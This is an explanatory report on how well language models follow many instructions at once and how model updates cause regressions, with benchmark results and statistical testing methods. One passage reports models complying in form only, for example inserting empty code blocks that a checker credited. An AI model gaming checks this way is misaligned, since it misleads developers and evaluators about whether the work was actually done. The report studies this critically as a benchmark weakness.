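Both models exceed the calculated rates up to 20 rules and then fall far below them, so no fixed success rate per rule fits the results. Sonnet 5's 75% at 20 rules implies about 98.6% per rule. At that rate, it would meet all 40 rules 56% of the time and all 80 rules 32%. The added rules were the easier kind, which should have made the decline gentler, so each rule must have become harder to meet as the list grew. Some rules may have interfered with one another, since an essay with a fixed word range has limited room for dozens of required words.

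Sonnet 5 could have scored zero at 80 rules while still following most of them. A model with an independent 93% chance of following each rule would write a perfect essay about once in 330 attempts. Some of Gemini's failures at 40 rules and above had little to do with any particular rule, because the visible answer often contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal checking.

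### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested whether failures on different constraints are independent. Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types that a program can check. Vasileva then calculated the correlation between failures for each pair of constraints. The average was 0.07, which is close to independence.

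The main exceptions were constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly five sentences whose first letters spell "SOLAR". A model that writes six sentences breaks both constraints with one mistake. A model that refuses to answer, or runs out of space before it finishes, fails every constraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42% of individual constraints and every constraint in 39% of its answers, so most of its failures must have occurred together in the same answers. Llama 3.1 405B met slightly more individual constraints, 46%, but met every constraint in only 12% of its answers.

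Multiplying per-constraint success rates also gives the wrong result when the rates are averages over models. With eight constraints, the 15 models met each one 41% of the time on average, and 0.41⁸ is less than 0.1%, but they actually met all eight 5.7% of the time. For example, a model that meets each constraint 90% of the time would meet all eight 43% of the time, and a model at 10% would almost never do so. The two would average about 22%, whereas raising their average per-constraint rate of 50% to the eighth power gives 0.4%.

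GPT-5.5 did best, but its share of fully correct answers still fell below half at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, the share fell below half at three or fewer. The constraints were hard, though, and included writing sentences that correctly state their own word count. The output limit also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes).

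Telling models to plan first didn't help. Having them check and revise their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, let some models handle one or two more constraints. The gain from five attempts was only about two-fifths of what it would have been if the attempts were independent, because the models tended to repeat the same failure.

### From 500 keywords to 5,000

The best-known test with long lists of instructions is IFScale, introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025). The model must write a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500 words taken from American companies' annual reports, and a program checks for exact matches. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when the list had 500. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined, GPT-4.1 declined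 steadily as the lists grew, and some smaller models' scores fell sharply while the lists were still short.

A year later these numbers were badly out of date. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported new results from the test. Arize, which sells AI evaluation tools, first retested three of the original models and got similar curves. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of the words when asked for 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half at 5,000.

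This is good evidence for the reply that newer models cope with longer instructions, and other tests also support it. In Vasileva's experiment, GPT-5.2 fell below half at two constraints and GPT-5.5 at seven. Goldstein and colleagues found that adding constraints to other sections of a document barely lowered Kimi K3's score on a given section, while the small GPT-5 nano lost about 5.5% with each step.

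But instructions to include a word are unusually easy to follow in large numbers, because the model can satisfy each one anywhere in the text and nothing it writes later can undo that. A word limit or a ban can be broken by any later sentence. Vasileva found that success rates fell twice as fast for constraints on structure, such as the number of sentences, as for constraints on words. Arize also scores the share of words included, so 99% on 5,000 words means about 50 are missing.

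Arize concludes that a prompt with 2,000 instructions "is probably going to work". That is hard to accept for mixed rules, because in Eliav's experiment Sonnet 5, a newer model than Opus 4.7, never followed all 80. But the two experiments had no leading model in common, so some of the difference in results may come from differences between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5. Neither experiment included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is better at following longer instructions, though it gives no figure.

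### Forgetting, token compliance and conflict

A score doesn't show why a model missed an instruction, though different causes need different remedies. IFScale, which asks models to include a list of words in a report, separates two kinds of miss. A model that writes "accountable" when the list requires "accountability" presumably kept track of the word but got the form wrong. If no related word appears, the model may have lost track of the instruction altogether. With 500 words on the list, Llama 4 Scout left words out about 35 times as often as it altered them. Models also missed words late in the list more often than early ones, and this difference was largest with lists of about 150 to 200 words. With 300 or more, they missed words throughout the list.

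A model can fail to follow an instruction that it can still find. In a separate experiment, Eliav asked models for facts in long documents, and they answered 98% to 100% of the questions correctly at up to 64,000 tokens. So a model that breaks a rule from a two-page prompt could probably still quote the rule. It fails to apply the rule while writing, and a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in) won't fix that.

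Models sometimes follow an instruction in form only. When Vasileva's constraints called for blocks of code, 82% of the passing answers contained empty blocks, and all of GPT-5.5's did. The checker still gave them full credit. The test design is partly responsible, because an essay on renewable energy has no obvious use for code. IFScale has a similar weakness when it gives many instructions. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list, and its reports became less coherent.

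The third possibility is that two instructions conflict and the model drops one. Vasileva tested which one models drop, using 444 prompts whose instructions could not all be followed. When a ban on a letter clashed with a required word, such as avoiding "e" but including "telephone", models included the word 73% of the time and never obeyed the ban. When a ban on digits clashed with a requirement for numbers that add up to a given total, models followed the ban instead. All 15 models showed the same pattern.

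Accidental conflicts between instructions can look like a weakness in the model. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, a test that puts up to 20 constraints from a pool of 21 into the system prompt for a marketing email, product review, help page or staff memo. Two of these constraints can conflict, because one requires the body to be written as lists made only with dashes and the other requires two to three paragraphs. The table shows how often each model followed them.

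| Model | Dash lists only | Two to three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.6% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.2% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.6% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 7.0% | 94.5% |

Purpura and colleagues treat the low list scores as weaknesses of particular models. But with random selection from the pool, about 63% of the prompts that ask for lists also ask for paragraphs. A model that always wrote paragraphs for those prompts and lists for the rest would score about 37% on lists. Qwen3 scores close to that. DeepSeek-R1 probably does have a problem with lists, because its score of 7% is too low for this explanation.

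The same overlap may affect the test's finding that nearly all the models followed a smaller share of the constraints once a prompt had more than 15. Half of the prompts with 15 constraints contain both the list and the paragraph rule, and about 90% of those with 20 do. Longer prompts are therefore also more contradictory, as they tend to be in real products where several people have added rules over the years.

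### Rules in the system prompt

MOSAIC tests rules only in the system prompt. Eliav moved the same block of rules between the system prompt and the user's message. No model met all 160 rules in the largest block, so the results here are the share of individual rules followed. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 6.6 points higher when the rules were in the user's message, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 8.7 points lower. Placement made no measurable difference for Sonnet 5. A vendor's score from tests with instructions in the user's message can therefore be too high or too low for an application that relies on a system prompt.

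A constraint's position in the list also affects how reliably it is followed, and the direction again varies by model. In MOSAIC, the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral did better on later ones. The common advice to put the most important rule first would have helped with only some of these models.

Most of these rules are easy for a program to check, but real system prompts also describe how the assistant should behave. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent running on GPT-4o that led people through reflection exercises in a randomized trial. With the instruction "avoid long responses", the agent averaged 3.8 sentences per turn. A later prompt set a limit of two sentences, and the average fell to 2.3, still over the limit.

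The prompt also told the agent to ask gently challenging questions. It did so 1.2% of the time, and more than half of the participants finished all four activities without being asked one. The researchers compared the two prompts and found that the instruction to challenge people had no effect. GPT-4o is an old model, and they don't rule out that another wording would have worked. Still, an operator who checked only the length of the replies would have thought the agent was following its prompt fairly well.

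Benchmarks may lean towards countable rules because other rules are hard to grade. For *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026), a test of system messages with images, human reviewers rejected 23% of the constraints on what the model is supposed to know but only 3% of those on format. This made the grading cleaner but reduced the share of hard-to-grade rules in the test.

### Requests spread over several turns

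A test of long conversations has to distinguish between a model breaking an instruction and a model answering before the instruction was given. Suppose a user writes "Plan a weekend in Rome", then "We're vegetarian", then "Keep it under €300". A steakhouse in the first plan breaks no instruction, because the user hadn't yet said they were vegetarian. If the steakhouse is still in the plan after the third message, the model has failed to follow the second.

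*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) uses simulated users who reveal at most one piece of a request per turn. In one experiment, the researchers split each of 31 requests into two pieces, then three, and so on up to eight. Both models they tested did worse even when requests were split in two. Their best performance fell only a little, but their results varied much more between attempts.

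Once the last piece arrives, the model has the same information as if the request had come all at once, so missing information can't directly explain a bad final answer. It may do so indirectly, because a model that guesses at missing details in its first answer may keep building on that guess. The experiment can't fully separate this from the effect of more turns, because splitting the request both adds turns and delays information.

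The researchers concede that their conversations can seem "unrealistic and adversarial", since real users often give most of the details at once. The result for two pieces partly answers this objection, because users commonly send one follow-up message. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra takes in new requirements and answers side questions without losing track of the task, but again gives no measurement.

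*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gives models the knowledge and plan they need, so they don't fail for lack of information. Models still failed when simple tasks became longer, which the researchers attribute to mistakes in carrying out the steps. Larger models completed many more turns. The paper points out that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing about 690. A benchmark of single messages would show a difference of less than one percentage point between them.

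To tell the two causes apart, users can put every requirement from a failed conversation into one message and try it several times, each in a new chat. If the model usually succeeds, the order or number of turns was the problem. If it keeps failing, the request is too hard for the model or has conflicting requirements.

### Files that an agent reads

Coding agents get many of their instructions from project files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that the agent adds the file to its prompt at the start of a session and keeps it there throughout. The agent therefore has to follow the rules while also processing everything it reads and writes afterwards.

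Instructions for agents tend to be long. Those in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly. The most detailed recent test, *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), has 60 coding jobs, each with several user messages and 25 to 35 rules. The researchers spread the rules across the system prompt, project files, skills, tool descriptions and user messages, and graded each rule from the record of what the agent did.

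An agent may appear to obey a rule that matches what it would have done anyway. To find such rules, the researchers ran tasks without them and recorded what the models did, though some rules were labeled by human judgment instead. The table shows the share of rules each model followed, for five of the 12 models.

| Model | All rules | Rules against habit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
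| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% |

All 12 models did worse on rules that went against their habits. The table understates the difference because the total in the first column includes those rules, which make up about half of it. On the remaining rules, Opus 4.7 must have scored roughly 94%.

The grading is the weak point of this test. GPT-5.2 was involved in 87% of the verdicts. In an earlier check with slightly different settings, the automatic verdicts matched human ones 69% of the time, and a different judge model agreed on only 62% of a small sample. Huang and colleagues therefore don't rely on differences between neighboring models. The gap for rules that go against a model's habits is more reliable, because it was larger, averaging 13 points, when only programs did the checking.

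In a smaller experiment, nine older models received contradictory rules from two places. On average, the models gave equal weight to rules in the system prompt, project files and the user's message, and they usually followed any of these over rules in tool or skill descriptions. A user who types an exception to a project rule therefore can't count on the model following it just because it came last. Newer models may rank these sources differently, since OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to skills and project files.

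Sometimes a model seems to have stopped following instructions because it no longer receives them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent by default reads a project's AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md. A developer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md can therefore switch off the team's AGENTS.md without warning.

Following a configuration file may not improve a coding agent's work either. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes an ETH Zurich study in which such files tended to lower agents' success on real Python tasks and raised costs by more than 20%. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) notes that other researchers dispute whether the files hurt or help. An agent that obeys a rule to run every test after each small change will score well on Harness-IF but may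 run out of time or money before it fixes the bug.

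## How can a new version get worse while its scores rise, and how would a user notice?

Suppose a company keeps 1,000 prompts from its own product and runs them on the old and new versions of a model. The old version passes 900 and the new one passes 920, so the score rises by two points. Sorting the prompts by how each version did gives a fuller picture:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
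|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version fails | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The 50 prompts that the old version passed and the new one fails are negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of everything the old version got right:

negative flip rate = negative flips / cases the old version passed = 50 / 900 ≈ 5.6%

More than one in twenty of the requests that used to work now fail. The two scores don't show this, because 20 gains and no losses would also raise the total from 900 to 920. The losses may also matter more to customers than the gains. People build their work around requests that succeed and give up on those that fail, so they may send the 50 lost requests every day but have long since stopped trying the 70 repaired ones.

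### How common are negative flips?

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in real updates of open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They tested mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, and always took the model's most probable answer. These are some of the results:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers lost |
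|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MBPP (short programs) | +2.8 | 40 of 296 (13.5%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MATH (competition problems) | +23.6 | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam) | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

In one of the lost GSM8K problems, Judy teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who each pay $15. Qwen2.5 gave the correct total for the week, $7,425. Qwen3 gave $2,925, the result of counting the weekday classes for only one day.

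The highest rates exaggerate how much the models lost, because some of the old versions' right answers were lucky guesses. If an old model guesses correctly on a question with four options, a new model that also guesses will get it wrong 75% of the time. Gemma 1.1 answered only 29% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so its right answers probably include many guesses. The 2.6% for Qwen on GSM8K is more informative, since the old version already solved about 90% of the problems. None of these tests measures instruction-following, and the models are small, so the rates may not apply to a product such as GPT-6 Astra.

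### Can anyone predict which cases will break?

Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that would mark the requests an update would break. With such a sign, a developer could send those requests to the old version or to a person. The simplest candidate was the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer. Other candidates compared the two versions, for instance by measuring how differently they rated the same text.

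Sheng and Lu scored each sign by how often it ranked a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing at random would score 50%. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 82–85% as a sign when they counted only questions the old model had answered correctly. Those questions can't be identified in a deployed product, and across all questions the score fell to 59–63%.

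On harder mathematics and on programming, comparing the two versions added useful information more often, but the best sign changed from one update to the next. Combining several signs rarely beat the best single one. The old model's low confidence predicted negative flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions but poorly on programs, so the flips weren't simply the cases that were hard for the old model.

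Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the most successful trial, with Gemma on programming problems, this repaired five of the 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. With Llama on another programming test, it repaired 31% of the flips but didn't raise accuracy, because the old model failed just as many problems that the new one would have solved. Sheng and Lu chose the signs after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do worse. Many of the signs also require access to the model's internal values, which closed products don't offer, so customers of those products have to run their prompts on the new version to find out which ones now fail.

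### The same update under two prompts

How much a new version breaks also depends on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept two prompts fixed while they replaced the model. Each model graded how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with human ones. With the UMBRELA prompt, the model gives the grade directly, while with EXAM it rates how well the passage answers each question in a list, and the grade is derived from those ratings. The table gives the percentage of grades that exactly matched the human ones on one of the two datasets.

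| Model | UMBRELA (direct grade) | EXAM (list of questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.8 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.6 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 36.1 | 56.4 |

GPT-5 mini scored 20 points lower than GPT-4o mini with one prompt and six points higher with the other. A vendor could test with either prompt and report the result truthfully, but customers who use the other prompt would see the opposite change.

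GPT-5 mini lost about half of GPT-4o mini's correct judgments under UMBRELA. Yu and colleagues describe the loss as 28% of the correct judgments, but it must be 28% of all judgments. GPT-4o mini was right 56–60% of the time on the two datasets, so losing 28% of its correct judgments would have lowered the score by at most 17 points, and the score fell by more than 20. On the same reading, Llama 3.1 lost nearly 30% of Llama 3's correct judgments under UMBRELA even though its overall score rose by more than half. Small updates lost much less, such as 2.3% of all judgments between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

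The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models in nearly 12,000 lost cases. With UMBRELA, the most common fault (31%) was that the newer model gave too much weight to a single keyword or constraint. In another 14%, it applied the grading criteria too rigidly. With EXAM, 18% of the failures had sound reasoning followed by a grade that contradicted it. These shares are rough, because a model from the same family classified the cases and the researchers checked only 50 by hand. Exact matching also counts a change from 2 to 1 as a loss, although two people could easily disagree about such a grade.

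The study implies that anyone who tests a product with a judge model should use the same judge for both versions. Otherwise, a change in score may come from the judge instead of the product. Whenever the judge does change, the company should check it against human grades again.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Developers usually leave some of what they want out of their prompts. For example, a developer may not tell a travel assistant to mention visas because the model has always done so. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models still meet such unstated requirements after an update.

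They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and the ten varied so that every requirement appeared in some prompts and not in others. A program or a judge model then checked every answer against all 20. The judge models agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

The models often did what the developer wanted without being told. In 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They were best at guessing requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and worse at ones that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather.

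Yang and colleagues then compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B, calculating how each update changed the success rate for every combination of prompt and requirement. Most rates stayed about the same or improved, but 22.9% got worse. When the prompt didn't state the requirement, 5.9% of the rates fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated requirements. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

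Strictly speaking, the new version didn't disobey any instructions in these cases. It may even have followed the written prompt more closely, as the literal model did with the letting agent's inspection report. But the developer's product used to give skimmable answers and now often doesn't. A test that checks only whether answers follow the written prompt would miss this change.

Writing every requirement into the prompt is the obvious remedy, but the models' success on the stated requirements fell by up to 19% as their number grew. Software that chose which requirements to state raised accuracy by 4.8% on average and could shorten the prompt by 43%. However, a shorter prompt relies more on the model's default behavior, which the next update may change. Developers who take the vendors' advice to delete old instructions face the same risk, so they should keep testing for any rule they remove.

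### A sharp drop inside a steady average

Averaging over different qualities can hide a loss, just as averaging over prompts can. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 49 models on conversations in which GPT-5.5 played a user who wanted emotional support. Judge models scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including advice restraint, which means listening instead of offering solutions when the user wants to be heard.

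From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for advice restraint fell by 2.44 points, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 3.17. The average of all nine qualities fell by only 0.32. Because the nine scores are weighted equally, the drop in advice restraint lowered the average by just 0.27. Of the 26 updates the researchers compared, this was the only one in which advice restraint fell by more than a point. A counseling company that looked only at the average would have seen almost no change.

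The size of the drop is less certain than the interval suggests. In a later experiment, the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave GPT-5's ordinary answers 5.9, while two judges from other companies gave the same answers between 8.1 and 8.5. Those two might also have found a smaller drop from GPT-4.1. The researchers had no firm human standard to check the judges against, since people disagree a good deal about what makes a reply supportive.

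### Changed behavior or lost ability?

The later experiment tested whether GPT-5 could still hold back advice. In the system prompt, Huang and colleagues told it to reflect and validate, and to give advice only if asked. GPT-5's score rose from 5.9 to 9.3, above the 8.3 that GPT-4.1 reached without the instruction. The two outside judges measured smaller rises of 1.7 and 1.5 points. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 still had the ability, but its defaults suppressed it.

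The distinction goes back to a dispute in 2023, when many users suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recounts that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between the two versions. Many people took this as proof of decline.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a model's behavior can change without its ability declining. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its programs. Chat windows use these marks to display code boxes, but they cause an error when the answer is run exactly as written. The test didn't check whether the code inside the marks was correct, so it couldn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

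The reply is right about ability, but a developer whose software stopped working in June still needs a fix. The distinction mainly helps the developer decide what to try next. Removing the marks takes one line of code, and restoring GPT-5's restraint took one instruction. If several clear rewordings also fail, the developer may have to stay with the old version or choose another product.

### A regression that disappeared

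An earlier draft by Huang and colleagues also reported a 0.63-point drop in advice restraint from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. They later withdrew it. The two versions shared only four scenarios, and the rest of the comparison used different conversations for each.

The researchers then ran both versions on the same 30 scenarios. Opus 4.7 scored 0.30 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to +0.75. They call this an improvement, but the interval includes zero, so there may have been no change. Because the result concerns supportive conversation, it doesn't settle the users' dispute over whether Opus 4.7 ignored instructions.

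Reversals like this are common with small samples. *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection* (2026), a study of how models amend patent claims, found an effect of +0.84 for GPT-5.4 in a trial run with ten cases per condition, but −0.12 with 300 cases. A user who finds a new model better or worse after trying four favorite prompts could also see that result reverse with more prompts.

### Comparing two versions on real prompts

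A user can avoid most of these problems by running both versions on one fixed set of prompts and recording pass or fail for each. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set that covers a product's main uses and its past failures. The developer reruns it whenever the model version, the prompt template or the underlying documents change. The answers can differ between runs as long as they still meet the requirements.

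Prompts that the old version failed are good for catching known problems, but they bias the comparison toward the new version. If they make up a third of the test, almost any new version will look better. To estimate how often real customers will encounter failures, the company also needs a random sample of their requests. It can report the results for the two groups separately.

The test should use the settings that customers get, including the system prompt, any examples, the reasoning effort and the limit on output length. Any of these can change the result by more than a typical update does. If the company also writes a few versions of each important request, it can calculate reliable@k for the old and new models and see whether one depends more on exact wording.

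Users need to repeat runs because a model's answers can vary without any update. If a model passes a certain prompt 80% of the time, it will pass on one run and fail on the next in 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2). Running the old version twice shows how many apparent losses come from chance. If 40 prompts pass on the old version's first run but fail on its second, and 50 pass on the old version but fail on the new one, the update probably broke far fewer than 50.

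Vendors often offer a model under a dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Using the dated name keeps a product from moving to a new version without warning, but only until the vendor retires the old one. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. When Huang and colleagues tried to use five older Claude versions as judges in May 2026, Anthropic's service returned an error for all of them. A company should therefore save the old model's answers before the model is retired.

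A model can also change without getting a new name. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests. Rerunning a small part of the test set every week or so could catch such a fault early.

Once the lost cases are counted, the most useful next step is to read them. If most of them lack something the prompt never asked for, the developer can add the request and rerun the test. But rewriting the prompt until the same cases pass may only fit it to those cases. The developer can avoid this by holding back half the test cases for a final check. Running the rewritten prompt on the old version also shows how much of the gain comes from the prompt.

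### Is a gain of 20 prompts real?

In the example at the start, the new version gained 70 prompts and lost 50. McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce such a difference. It ignores the 880 prompts on which both versions did equally well, because they don't show which version is better. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the formula in its usual form:

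χ² = (gains − losses)² / (gains + losses) = (70 − 50)² / (70 + 50) ≈ 3.33

If the two versions were equally good, each changed prompt would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and a difference of 20 or more in either direction would occur about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07). Researchers usually require less than 5%, so even the improvement in the headline score is uncertain.

An exact version of the test treats each changed prompt as a coin toss and calculates the probability that 120 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 70 to 50. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.08. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains this version with "fixes" and "breaks". In its example, a new method fixes eight of 20 cases and breaks one, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. This small test provides slightly stronger evidence of an improvement than the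 one with 1,000 prompts, because nearly all its changes go the same way.

The same gain in score is therefore stronger evidence of improvement when there are fewer losses. If the new version had gained 25 prompts and lost 5, the score would still have risen from 900 to 920, but the p-value would be below 0.001. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a vendor publishes only the two scores.

McNemar's test only compares the number of gains with the number of losses. A p-value of 0.07 doesn't mean that the two versions are equally good or that the 50 losses don't matter. If five of those losses are on prompts that calculate customers' bills, the company should fix those five whatever the p-value is. It should also be careful when testing many categories separately, because with 20 categories and a 5% threshold, chance alone will produce about one false alarm on average.

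### How many prompts are enough?

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of prompts a comparison needs. For a 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is approximately:

number of prompts = 7.85 × variance of the differences / (difference in pass rates)²

The variance is calculated by scoring each prompt 1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for no change. In the example, 12% of prompts changed and the difference was two points, so the variance is 0.12 − 0.02², or about 0.12. The formula gives roughly 2,350 prompts, more than twice as many as the company had.

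By the same formula, if an update changes the pass/fail result on 12% of IFEval's 541 prompts, the test can reliably detect only score differences of about four points or more. When both versions score above 95%, fewer results can change, so smaller differences become detectable.

Many published rankings don't meet this standard. Kotawala checked pairs of models on two public leaderboards. On one, 11 of 40 comparisons had too few questions to resolve the gap between the models. On the other, 12,032 questions were too few to resolve four of the nine gaps between neighbors in the top ten. On one test with 10,042 questions, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B were 0.46 points apart, and whether that gap was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold depended on the version of McNemar's test. The formula gave a p-value of 0.049, and the exact version gave 0.054.

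Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed. Across the 40 comparisons on the first leaderboard, using separate sets of questions would typically have required about twice as many. A company with a few hundred prompts therefore has good reason to keep the result for each prompt as well as the totals.

Sometimes a new version passes every test prompt. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still pass 300 prompts in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. After 300 straight passes, the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 straight passes.

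This calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what customers send. Ten wordings each of 30 requests also make 300 prompts, but they cover only 30 requests, and a model that handles one wording is likely to handle most of the others. Prompts from last year may not reflect what customers ask for now.

### A proposal to block bad updates

Chishti and colleagues propose making such tests a condition of every update. A company first writes a "production contract" stating what the model must do and how reliably. It then groups its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately. A "compatibility gate" compares the scores with the contract and holds back the update for review if any group falls short.

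Their example for a coding assistant requires that more than 95% of database programs pass their tests, all JSON output be valid, and no program have a security flaw. Because each requirement must be met separately, a better score for database programs can't make up for broken JSON, as it could if the scores were averaged.

The researchers tested this on seven Claude models, from Opus 3 and Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, with 25 prompts on login functions, data checking and structured output. They found several changes that would break software. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Haiku 3.5 added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. Database and login functions were more stable.

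The trial shows the method can find problems, but not how often updates cause them. The researchers ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand, through Claude's public website. The site doesn't give a fixed version number, and a developer who connects to the model directly would use a different system prompt. Some comparisons were between small and large models, so they weren't ordinary updates. The paper gives no pass rates.

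In one case, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safe-encoding test the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have changed something without announcing it. Ordinary variation between runs could also produce this result, and a handful of runs is too few to distinguish the two explanations.

The researchers admit that they set their thresholds by intuition, and choosing a threshold is probably the hardest part to get right. If a gate requires a model to pass all of 100 JSON prompts, and the model passes each one 99% of the time, the gate will block the update in 63% of test runs, even if the old version was no better. Lowering the threshold to 95% would nearly always let that model through, but it would also let through many models that fail three or four times as often. A larger set of prompts would help, because a model that passes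 all 25 prompts in a small set could still fail up to about 11% of the time.
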